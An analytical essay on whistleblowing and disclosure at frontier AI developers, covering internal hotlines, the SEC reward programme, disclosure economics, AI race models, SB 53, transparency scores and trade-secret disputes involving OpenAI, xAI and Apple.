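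Companies with busier internal hotlines had less legal trouble. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* reports that an increase of one standard deviation in hotline use was associated with 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and 9.1% less paid in settlements. The association was stronger over three years.

This is a correlation, and good management could explain both the busy hotlines and the fewer lawsuits. Ethical Systems notes that use was higher at older and more profitable companies. All the reports came from NAVEX's customers, so the comparison is between busy and quiet hotlines and doesn't show what happens when a company first sets one up. Many lawsuits come from customers or suppliers, who may not have had access to the hotline.

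FCPA Compliance Report's *Advantages of a Whistleblower Hotline*, based on an interview with Welch, adds that companies with strong reporting systems had fewer whistleblower reports to regulators. Of the research here, this comes closest to showing that an internal channel replaces an external one. But it is a second-hand account of another correlation, and it concerns reports to regulators rather than to the press.

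*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018) argues that a high number of internal reports may mean that a company's managers try to deal with problems early, and not necessarily that the company has more of them. Its examples are theft, harassment and financial manipulation. A company can often settle complaints like these by disciplining someone or correcting its accounts. A dispute over whether a model is safe enough to release is harder to settle, because the managers who receive the complaint may sincerely disagree with it.

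### Who exposed large frauds

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) traced who exposed each of the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In an early version of the paper, they credited employees with 19% of the cases, industry regulators with 16% and the media with 14%, and no single group with more than a fifth.

These figures do not show how many employees went to the press. A reporter who exposes a fraud often has a source inside the company, so some cases credited to the media may have begun with a leak. The study also excludes frauds that companies quietly corrected after an internal report.

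In the study, money made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. Through a qui tam suit, American law lets someone who knows of a fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. These suits are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% elsewhere. Health care may differ in other ways too, but employees in most industries had little to gain from exposing fraud. Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010) quotes the study's conclusion that employees without access to such suits "seem to lose from whistle blowing". In 82% of cases where the employee was named, that person reported losing their job, resigning under pressure or having their duties significantly changed.

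The early version also contains weak evidence that official routes can displace unofficial ones. In 2002, after Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which required listed companies to give staff a confidential way to report accounting concerns. The share of cases exposed by people with an explicit duty to look for fraud, such as auditors, rose from 35% before the Act to slightly more than half afterwards. But the Act also tightened auditing itself, and one of the largest audit firms had just failed over Enron, so the new channels may have had little to do with the increase.

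### When losing a job costs less

If fear of retaliation keeps people quiet, better protection should bring more reports. This is hard to test by comparing companies, because those that treat whistleblowers well differ in many other ways. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2020) instead studies large increases in unemployment benefits, which employers did not control and which reduce a worker's financial loss from being dismissed. It counts the safety complaints that employees at each workplace filed with the regulator.

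Complaints rose, and so did the violations and penalties that followed, which suggests that the extra complaints were not mostly groundless. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, judged by weak employee relations, internal controls and monitoring. This is better evidence of cause than a simple comparison of companies, although other changes in the local economy may coincide with a rise in benefits. The finding shows that people who fear for their income hold back reports they would otherwise make to an authority.

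Savings or benefits that make punishment less harmful could lead employees to leak instead of report. In the earlier model, an employee with legal protection valued a report at 23 and a leak at 20, so she reported. If new savings or benefits halved the harm that punishment would do her, from 40 to 20, the report would be worth 24 and the leak 30, so she would leak. The leak gains more value because it is more likely to be punished. A law that forbids retaliation only against people who report to approved recipients does not have this effect. Unemployment benefits may not either, since American states can refuse them to someone dismissed for misconduct, which could include leaking.

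It is less certain whether retaliation drives people to report outside the company. Surveys have often found that whistleblowers who went outside their organisation suffered more retaliation than those who stayed inside. Retaliation by a manager may have led them to go outside, or the company may have punished them for doing so. To find out which happened first, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first report onwards, but most surveys ask about events only after they are over.

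The evidence is clearer that people usually raise concerns inside the company before going outside. The Ethics Resource Center, an American research group, surveyed employees in 2011 and found that about 18% of those who had reported misconduct told someone outside the company, while only about 2% told outsiders and nobody inside. People who go outside therefore most often start with a manager, as Australian public servants did, so the company usually gets at least one chance to respond. Neither figure separates journalists from regulators, police or other outsiders.

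### Whether the threat of exposure prevents misconduct

A channel could also reduce leaks without anyone using it, if managers behave better because they know that staff can report them. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, tested this using the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created a programme of rewards for people who report securities violations. Berger and Lee explain that because the programme covered all listed American companies at almost the same time, there was no obvious group to compare them with.

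The study addressed this by using older laws in some states, which paid people who reported fraud at companies in which the state's pension fund had invested. Those companies had faced a similar threat before the federal programme began in 2011, so the programme should have affected them less. If the risk of fraud fell more at other companies, the programme was a plausible cause, since a general improvement in accounting would have affected both groups.

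The risk fell more at the newly exposed companies, which had not been subject to the state laws. Berger and Lee measured it with the F-score, which uses a company's accounts to estimate how likely they are to contain a serious misstatement. Scores at these companies fell by up to 22%, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*. Heemin Lee had earlier found that exposure to one of the state laws, which states adopted at different times between 1987 and 2010, cut the probability of accounting fraud by 7%.

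The F-score estimates the risk of fraud from a company's accounts, so unlike corruption convictions, it does not depend on whether wrongdoing is detected. But scores could also fall because managers learned to make their accounts look less suspicious. Pension funds also do not choose their investments at random, so the two groups of companies may have differed in ways that affected how they responded.

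Less fraud leaves employees with less to leak. Similarly, a frontier developer that fears a report to the Attorney General may follow its safety framework more closely, which would leave fewer violations to leak. But the federal and state laws in these studies paid whistleblowers and SB 53 does not, which weakens the inference. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that people filed more lawsuits when court decisions raised the rewards for exposing fraud against the government. Managers may worry less about exposure when whistleblowers are not paid.

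### How the SEC's programme works

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs the whistleblower programme that Dodd-Frank created. Someone who voluntarily provides original information can receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected if the information leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. By the end of the 2024 financial year, the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024).

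With some exceptions, the Commission must not disclose anything that could reasonably be expected to identify a whistleblower. It removes the case name and the percentage from the orders it publishes. A whistleblower can also stay anonymous to the Commission at first by filing through a lawyer.

This secrecy makes it harder for the next person to decide whether to report. *Going Dark(er)* (Platt, 2023) criticizes the Commission for publishing almost nothing that would help someone judge which kinds of tip succeed. In terms of the earlier model, confidentiality lowers the employee's chance of being punished, but it also leaves her unsure how likely her report is to achieve anything.

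A separate rule forbids any action to impede a person from contacting the Commission's staff about a possible violation. Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program* (2024) notes that this includes threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The Commission brought a record 11 cases under the rule in the 2024 financial year. In the largest, J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million over settlements that had discouraged hundreds of its clients from reporting. The rule protects contact with the Commission, so a company can still forbid its staff to give confidential documents to a newspaper.

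The latest figures are hard to interpret because two people, whom the Commission has not named, filed thousands of tips each year. The table excludes their tips where the Commission has reported their share, and compares the remaining tips with the number of enforcement actions of all kinds.

| Financial year | Tips | Tips without the two frequent filers | Awards | Enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
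| 2022 | 12,322 | No figure | $229 million | 760 |
| 2023 | 18,354 | About 11,000 | About $600 million | 784 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | About 11,000 | $255 million | 583 |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 15,000 | $60 million | 456 |
| 2026 | About 26,000 | No figure | $158 million | 348 |

The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) shows that the Commission rewarded 48 people in 2025, and National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026) gives a figure of 65 for 2026. In 2025 there was roughly one reward for every 300 genuine tips, but most rewards relate to tips from earlier years, and an insider with documents is far more likely to receive one than the average person who sends a tip.

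Enforcement more than halved between 2023 and 2026, with no sign that tips also fell. This seems to count against the idea that people report only where the recipient acts. However, cases take years, so many tipsters may not have noticed the decline. Many are also investors or other outsiders, who don't risk their jobs by reporting and have no company secrets to leak. The figures don't measure how many employees gave up on the Commission and went to a reporter instead.

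### Did rewarded insiders try the company first?

When Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme, many companies feared that rewards would lead staff to bypass internal channels. The SEC's *2021 Annual Report* (2021) gives some reassurance. About 60% of the people rewarded that year were current or former insiders. According to the law firm Jackson Lewis, over 75% of those insiders had first raised their concerns internally or knew that the company was already aware of the problem. The SEC's *2019 Annual Report* (2019) records that seven of the eight people rewarded in 2019 had told the company.

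The programme encourages insiders to report internally but does not require it. Reporting internally can increase an insider's reward, and if she goes to the Commission within 120 days, it treats her report as if she had made it on the day she told the company. In one case from 2024, this worked as intended. An employee kept reporting a problem internally until the employer investigated and turned itself in, and the Commission awarded the employee more than $37 million.

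The law also gives employees a reason to report outside the company. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. An employee who has told only her manager has to rely on other laws, such as Sarbanes-Oxley, so a cautious lawyer may advise her to contact the Commission early.

The 75% figure describes a small and unusual group. It leaves out employees who had no reason to approach the Commission because their companies fixed the problem, and those who went to the press and never sought a reward. It therefore supports the claim that insiders usually try the company first, but it doesn't measure how often the company's response kept a story out of the news. There is also no recent figure. Platt found that the Commission had published the statistic every year since 2014 but dropped it from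 its 2022 report without explanation.

### The complaint about OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI whistleblowers relied on the rule on contracts in July 2024. They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to give up their right to a federal whistleblower reward and to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. They asked the Commission to make OpenAI produce every contract containing a non-disclosure clause and to fine the company for each improper contract. The alleged restrictions went further than the non-disparagement clauses in OpenAI's exit agreements because they covered what staff could tell the government.

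Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave the whistleblowers' letter to Reuters, so a regulator, a lawmaker and the press were all involved within days. No outcome of the complaint is publicly known. The Commission does not normally confirm investigations, so it may have taken no action, closed the matter privately or kept the case open. As far as an OpenAI employee could see, the press coverage produced a response and the complaint did not.

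The Commission's authority is also limited. It could act if a developer misled investors about a model's dangers, but not merely because the developer released a dangerous model that it had described accurately.

### Frances Haugen and Tyler Shultz

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal research before she left the company in 2021, including findings about Instagram's effect on some teenage girls. She had been in contact with a Wall Street Journal reporter since late 2020, and the newspaper began publishing its stories in September 2021. Her lawyers also filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, arguing that Facebook had misled investors about what it knew. In October she appeared on television and then testified to a Senate committee.

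Each recipient did something the others could not. The complaints to the Commission put part of her disclosure under federal protection, but only because her lawyers could describe harm to users as deception of investors. The newspaper informed the public, and the Senate could question her publicly. Her lawyers gave Congress redacted copies of the documents they had sent to the Commission. A group of news organisations later obtained those copies, so material disclosed through official channels also reached the press.

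Tyler Shultz, an employee of Theranos, raised his concerns inside the company before he went to the press. Theranos claimed it could run many tests on a few drops of blood. In 2014 Shultz, whose grandfather sat on the board, told the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, that he doubted the tests were accurate. Using a false name, he also asked New York State's laboratory regulators about how the company checked its machines, and an official told him that the practice he described broke the rules. The company's president answered his concerns with a scornful email, and Shultz resigned. The following year he became a source for John Carreyrou of The Wall Street Journal, whose first article appeared in October 2015.

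Theranos's lawyers pressured Shultz heavily, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal costs. His former colleague Erika Cheung complained to the federal laboratory regulator shortly before the first article. Inspectors found serious problems, and in 2016 the regulator moved to close the laboratory and ban Holmes from the business. In 2022, a jury convicted her of defrauding investors.

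Shultz would probably not have spoken to a reporter if Holmes had taken his concerns seriously, so his case gives some support to the idea that a working internal channel prevents leaks. Haugen's case supports it less, because she wanted the public and Congress to see Facebook's research, and an answer from the Commission would not have given her that. In both cases regulators and the press made each other more effective, because officials could demand records that a reporter could not get, and publicity made it harder for officials to drop the matter.

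### What pilots have that AI staff lack

In December 1974 an airliner's crew misread their instructions, descended too early on the way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, responded by inviting pilots to report mistakes. Many pilots did not trust the agency because it could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports.

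NASA still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send it a report about anything that seemed unsafe. Its analysts may call the sender for details, then remove the sender's name and return the identifying part of the form. They send warnings to people who can fix the hazard and publish anonymised reports in a searchable public database. NASA has received more than two million reports.

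The person who reports also gets limited immunity. If the regulator later finds that she broke a rule, it will normally impose no penalty as long as she filed within ten days, did not act deliberately and has not had another violation in the past five years. The immunity does not cover crimes or accidents, and it does not bind her employer. The regulator may still record the violation.

No one seems to have measured whether the system reduced leaks. A large share of the reports concern the pilot's own mistakes, which pilots are unlikely to take to a newspaper, so without the system they would probably have stayed silent more often than leaked. The number of reports is also a poor measure of how safe flying is, because pilots choose whether to file. The system does show that people will report in very large numbers to someone who has no power to punish them.

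SB 53 gives AI staff no equivalent of NASA, which receives pilots' safety reports. Independent evaluators such as METR come closest, since they have the technical knowledge and no power to punish, but they depend on the companies for access, and SB 53 does not protect reports to them. The law also gives no immunity for honest mistakes. If an engineer approved a flawed test and later reported it, SB 53 would protect her from retaliation for a report that met its conditions, but the company could still discipline her for approving the test. Pilots can also report any hazard, however minor, without meeting conditions like SB 53's.

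NASA's database would be difficult to copy for AI. Thousands of crews fly the same routes in the same aircraft, so an anonymised flight report could have come from almost any of them. An anonymised report of an unusual AI failure might point to one team, much as California's incident figures could point to one company. Immunity from the state would also help AI engineers less, because they mostly fear losing their jobs, whereas pilots fear losing their licences.

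## How does competition change what companies disclose and what insiders risk?

Airlines lose little when their rivals read about a confusing approach to an airport. A frontier AI developer that described a failed safety test in the same detail could show competitors how it trains its models and how far ahead it is. Economists use the term "proprietary cost" for what a company loses when rivals learn from its disclosures. This cost affects how much a company publishes and how severely it treats employees who release information it wanted to keep private.

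### Why silence should look bad

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) argued that companies have a reason to reveal even mediocre results when no law requires it. Buyers know that a company with good news would share it, so they treat silence as a bad sign.

Suppose each AI developer's safety quality is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. Outsiders can check anything a developer publishes, and they assume a silent developer has the average quality of all the silent ones. If nobody publishes, that average is 50, so every developer above 50 gains by publishing. Once they have, the average of the rest falls to 25, so those between 25 and 50 gain by publishing too. This continues until every developer except the worst has a reason to publish.

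Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that the process stops early if disclosure has a proprietary cost. If that cost is c, measured in the same units as quality, a developer publishes only if its quality minus c exceeds the average quality of the silent developers. If everyone below some threshold t stays silent, that average is t/2. A developer at the threshold is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c. If c is 20, the 40% of developers with quality below 40 stay silent. If c rises to 30, 60% stay silent, and at 50 nobody publishes.

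The same example shows how many companies have something for a worried employee to expose. With c at 20, outsiders assume every silent developer has a quality of 20. Those between 20 and 40 are safer than outsiders assume, so a leak of their true quality would improve their reputation. Staff at developers below 20 know that their employer is overrated. When c rises to 30, the share of overrated developers rises from 20% to 30%. Fiercer competition can therefore increase the number of companies with damaging secrets, even if no employee becomes more willing to leak.

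Real outsiders may also be less suspicious than Grossman and Milgrom assumed. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory experiment in which some players could hide a number from others who had to guess it. Revealing the number was free, but the guessers were not sceptical enough about silence, so players with low numbers gained by hiding them. Silence can also work because outsiders may not know whether the company has any information to reveal, as Ronald Dye (1985) argued in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. If a company publishes no result for a deception test, readers cannot tell whether the model failed it or nobody ran it, but the engineer who would have run the test would know.

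### What a duty on every rival changes

A disclosure duty prevents developers from staying silent, and in the example this leaves every previously silent developer worse off. When c is 20, a silent developer of quality 35 is credited with 20, but under the duty it gets 35 − 20 = 15. A developer of quality 10 falls from 20 to −10.

But a duty that binds every company also lets each one learn from its rivals' reports. If each developer values the extra reports the law requires from its competitors at 15, the developer of quality 35 ends up with 30 and is better off than before. The developer of quality 10 still loses, as it should if the purpose is to expose weak safety work. A company far ahead of the others might lose too, because it has less to learn from them.

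In *Forcing Firms to Talk*, Admati and Pfleiderer (2000) gave a different argument for compulsory disclosure. A company's disclosure also helps investors value similar companies, but the company bears the whole cost, so it will often disclose too little. The same could happen with safety research. Suppose a developer discovers that a widely used test misses half of all deceptive behaviour. In arbitrary units, publishing this would cost the developer 20 and earn it 12 in credit, while customers, regulators and other developers would gain 30. The developer would lose 8 by publishing, so it stays silent, even though the total benefit of 42 exceeds the cost of 20.

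Admati and Pfleiderer found that a minimum disclosure standard sometimes improves welfare and sometimes does not, because it can force companies to produce information that costs more than it is worth.

SB 53 imposes this kind of common duty, but unevenly. Large developers must publish much more than smaller ones, so they give their smaller rivals more information than they receive. Because companies can redact trade secrets, the duty also works best on facts that are of little use to competitors, which a company might have published anyway.

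### When knowing about rivals makes a race riskier

More openness between competitors can also be dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, the chance that its AI will cause no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe success at 1, any disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them.

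In one example, two teams have capabilities that are random numbers between 0 and 1, and e is 1, so a rival's success is worth nothing to either team. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, each does best by choosing a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

If both teams know both capabilities and one leads by 0.3, the leader must cut its safety level to 0.3 to be sure of winning. If it chose 0.5, the second team could win by choosing just under 0.2. The second team's AI would then probably cause a disaster, but the team prefers a small chance of safe success to certain defeat. When the leader chooses 0.3, the second team can't overtake it even by giving up safety entirely, and the chance of disaster is 70%. Across all possible pairs of teams, the average lead is one-third, so the average chance of disaster is about 67%, compared with 50% when neither team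 knew either capability.

Armstrong and his colleagues called this effect of information surprising. They also found that more teams and more enmity can increase the danger. But the result depends on strong assumptions: one team wins everything, the teams cannot make binding agreements, no regulator can punish recklessness, and safety precautions always slow a team down. The harmful information in the model is about capability. Analyzing a law that made teams reveal how careful they were, so that others could hold them to it, would require a different model.

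Later work makes the conclusion more conditional. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, worried that sharing source code, science and possibly information on capabilities could make an AI race closer, but was more positive about sharing safety techniques and goals. Han and colleagues (2020), in *To Regulate or Not*, modelled a population of developers that can follow or ignore safety precautions and copy whoever does well. Whether regulation helped or did harm depended on how soon a developer could win, how likely an accident was and how likely a reckless developer was to get caught.

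These models support caution about which facts a law makes public more than they support secrecy in general. One document can contain both kinds of fact. A summary of a test for dangerous cyber abilities shows how carefully the company tested the model, but also how good the model is at hacking. Confidential reports to officials avoid this problem because rivals never read them. Leaks give much less control over what rivals learn. The sources for the November 2026 Axios report were worried about safety, but they also told every competitor that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far ahead of their public ones. There is no evidence that any developer sped up as a result, though such news could make a lagging one do so.

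### What companies do when secrets become more valuable

Evidence from other industries supports Verrecchia's argument. Li, Lin and Zhang (2018), in *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure*, studied the inevitable disclosure doctrine, which lets a court stop someone from taking a job with a competitor if she could hardly avoid using her old employer's secrets there. Courts in different American states adopted the doctrine at different times, so the researchers could compare companies before and after.

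After a state adopted the doctrine, companies there revealed less about who their main customers were. This was probably because rivals who could no longer get this information by hiring someone had more to gain from reading it in a public filing, so disclosing it harmed the company more. Because courts adopted the doctrine, this is better evidence of cause than a comparison of secretive companies with open ones.

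Glaeser (2018), in *The Effects of Proprietary Information on Corporate Disclosure and Transparency*, found that companies that came to rely more on trade secrets disclosed less proprietary information but volunteered more of other kinds. Overall, they became less transparent. An AI developer could similarly publish long statements of its safety principles but report its test results only briefly.

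Both studies examined what listed companies tell investors, and neither concerned safety. California differs from the states in the first study because its courts have rejected the doctrine and its law voids most noncompete agreements. Rivals can already hire people who know a Californian developer's secrets. By Li, Lin and Zhang's reasoning, the developer should therefore lose slightly less by publishing them.

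### How open AI developers are

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how AI companies have responded to these pressures. It scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, each covering one piece of information a company could disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023.

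Part of that fall comes from a change in the measure. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. Seven companies reported on themselves, down from 14 the year before, and companies that did so scored considerably higher. Cases where a company stopped disclosing something it had disclosed before are firmer evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025, though it was still among the three highest scorers.

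Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all came in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to earn a high one. This would fit Verrecchia's model, in which a company stops disclosing once the cost of disclosure outweighs the credit it receives. However, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the scores mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, a wide gap for companies in the same business.

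The two explanations may be compatible. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses, which may want detailed documentation. They are also not among the leaders in building the most capable models, so they may have fewer secrets worth copying. The index did not measure proprietary costs, so it cannot show whether this explains their high scores.

Companies were most secretive about training data and computing power, since those details would help a competitor. They were more willing to publish results from tests of abilities and risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. This resembles the pattern Glaeser found. For an insider, the missing detail may matter most, because a result without its method doesn't show whether the test was too easy.

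The index does not yet measure any effect of SB 53, because it scored the companies' main models as of May 2025, before the law existed. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) was still reporting this edition in October 2026. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than others, mainly because they disclosed more about how people may use their models, but they may have been more open before they signed.

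### Redactions and vague promises

If a developer redacts a document it publishes under SB 53, it must keep the redacted information for five years, so an investigator with the power to demand that information could later check whether the redaction was justified.

No one seems to have counted the redactions in published safety frameworks, and a count would miss what companies withhold by writing vaguely. For example, a company could write that "reviewers must catch 90 of 100 planted violations before staff use a model" and redact the number 90. If it instead promised only to "assess monitoring before internal use", it would have nothing to redact, but readers would learn less and would not see that anything was missing.

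Vague disclosures also contain fewer promises that staff could catch the company breaking. A developer therefore has reason to write in general terms if it fears competitors, lawsuits or its own employees.

An outsider who reads the unredacted text can judge whether a company is withholding a trade secret or something embarrassing from the public. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that took effect in February 2026, provides for outside reviewers to read some of its risk reports with few or no redactions. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic can change it.

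### Rivals as readers of public records

Companies that must report to government have reason to fear FOI requests, because their competitors file them. For *FOIA, Inc.* (2016), the law professor Margaret Kwoka obtained logs showing who had sent requests to several US federal agencies. Businesses made about three-quarters of the requests at the Food and Drug Administration and more than two-thirds at the Securities and Exchange Commission. Journalists made only a small share, although Congress passed the law partly with them in mind.

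Kwoka found that businesses used the records to research competitors, prospective investments and government contracts. Drug companies, for example, could learn about conditions at other companies' factories from inspection reports. Some firms requested records in bulk and sold them to subscribers, so a company could study a rival without being named in the request logs.

If California's public-records law covered frontier developers' risk summaries, a competitor could request them all every quarter at almost no cost. That is a reasonable argument for SB 53's exemption, but the exemption also prevents reporters and researchers from getting the summaries through records requests.

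Federal law now protects commercial records in a similar way. FOIA exempts confidential commercial information, but from 1974 many courts applied this exemption only where release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much money each shop received through the food-stamp programme. It held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court did not decide whether the promise is always necessary. Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented in part, would also have required some genuine harm from release.

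Suppose a developer keeps a failed safety test private and gives the results to a federal agency that promises confidentiality. A reporter who requested the results would probably be refused, even if competitors could learn nothing useful from them. A request for a report that California's Attorney General gave to a federal agency under the same promise would probably also be refused. Unless the agency or the company chose to publish the test results, the public could learn about them only from a leak or a court case.

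### What an insider stands to lose

Competition for skilled staff has raised how much employees lose if they are fired. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, OpenAI paid Abdulrahman Alfozan $385,000 a year and gave him a $2.2 million equity grant when he joined in July 2025. If a grant of that size vested evenly over four years, an employee fired after 15 months would lose about $1.5 million, nearly four years' salary.

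In the earlier model, an employee who would lose 40 if punished preferred leaking (worth 20) to making a protected report to a regulator that rarely acts (worth 8). If equity doubles that loss to 80, leaking is worth 40 − 40 = 0 and reporting is worth 10 − 4 = 6, so she reports. Valuable equity could therefore reduce leaks even if the official channel doesn't improve. It could also keep people silent, because a report that delayed a launch or lowered the company's valuation would cost her money even if nobody punished her.

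This pressure weakens once the equity has vested and the employee can sell it. Former staff would then be freer to speak than current ones, unless a contract puts vested equity at risk, as OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements did. Researchers comparing leaks before and after SB 53 would need to consider vesting dates and share sales, because these could change how many people are willing to speak at about the same time as the law.

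Employees who distrust their employer can most easily escape it by moving to a rival, and California's rules on non-compete agreements make this easier. The chance of another well-paid job makes dismissal less harmful, but it probably helps people who leave quietly more than people who leak. A competitor may want an engineer's knowledge, but it may not want someone known for talking to reporters, because it has its own secrets to protect.

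Companies also sue over what departing staff take with them. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, whom OpenAI had been recruiting. The following month it sued OpenAI, claiming that former xAI employees had taken confidential information, including source code for the Grok chatbot. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in June 2026 and barred xAI from refiling it. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, or that he revealed any in a presentation he gave during recruitment.

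OpenAI won its case, but a large company can afford nine months of legal fees much more easily than an engineer can. An individual may face a separate suit, legal fees and a search of her devices before a judge decides whether she did anything wrong. Tyler Shultz's family had large legal bills even though Theranos had not sued him.

Apple's dispute with OpenAI suggests how far a search for a rival's secrets might go. In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees over the alleged theft of hardware designs. According to Mondaq's *Apple, OpenAI, And High-Tech Poaching*, Apple claims that one of them, Tang Tan, told job candidates to bring Apple parts to OpenAI interviews for "show and tell" sessions, and that the other, Chang Liu, used a security flaw to download files after he had left Apple.

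OpenAI and the two men deny the allegations and say that Apple's case relies on unauthorised monitoring of Liu's personal messages after he left Apple, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*. In November OpenAI filed its own claims, accusing Apple of getting confidential plans from an employee who spent six months at OpenAI and then returned to Apple. OpenAI also said that 400 people had left Apple to join it and that Apple wanted to intimidate others out of following them. No court has tested these claims yet. The case concerns consumer devices, but an AI engineer's former employer may likewise be able to read messages on a personal account she once used for work, whether she is contacting a journalist or looking for a job.

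### The federal immunity for reporting secrets

American trade-secret law protects information that has economic value because others don't know it, if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Companies therefore have a reason to restrict access and make staff sign confidentiality agreements, even if they don't expect leaks. The law could plausibly cover the results of a failed safety test, since knowing which safeguards don't work would save a competitor time.

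Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person is immune from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if she discloses a secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local government official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She is also immune if she includes the secret in a court document filed under seal.

This immunity is broader than SB 53's protection because it covers contractors and consultants as well as employees, and lets them report to any government official. For example, a contractor who finds that a company has lied about a safety test could give the evidence to California's Office of Emergency Services without losing a trade-secret case over it.

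In other ways it is narrower. It requires a suspected violation of law, so it doesn't cover a danger that breaks no law, and it doesn't cover disclosures to a journalist or an independent evaluator. It protects her only from liability for revealing the secret, so the company could still dismiss her unless another law forbade it. It also doesn't excuse her for breaking into files she had no right to open.

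Employers must mention the immunity in contracts that govern confidential information, or refer to a policy that does. If a company doesn't give an employee this notice, it cannot recover extra damages or legal fees if it later sues that employee. The penalty is modest, but it means many AI staff have probably signed a document explaining a lawful way to reveal their employer's secrets.

The immunity may not prevent a lawsuit, however. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. He argued that he was immune because he planned to report unlawful conduct. The federal court refused to dismiss the case because it did not yet know what the documents contained or whether he would use them only for that purpose. An employee who copies far more than her report needs makes it harder to show that reporting was her only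 purpose.

### Why companies tighten access for other reasons

Some secrecy at AI companies has nothing to do with critics of their safety work. One example is the case against Alfozan, a Saudi national accused of installing an audio recorder at OpenAI, though nobody has proved the allegations. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder in the back of a television in an executive conference room on about 30 September 2026. The department says security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October.

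Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, which carries a sentence of up to five years, but did not charge him with espionage. In October the FBI was considering an economic espionage charge, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI Explores Espionage Case Against Saudi OpenAI Suspect*. That charge could have rested on a plan to offer the information to the Saudi government, even if nobody there had recruited him.

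Prosecutors have since changed their position more than once. In November they told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. But on 23 November they said they had found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings on his computer, many of which might contain trade secrets, and that he seemed to have uploaded some to Dropbox, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026).

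The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that a judge ordered Alfozan's release the next day on a $1 million bond and said "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now". Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. The court has set his trial for 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

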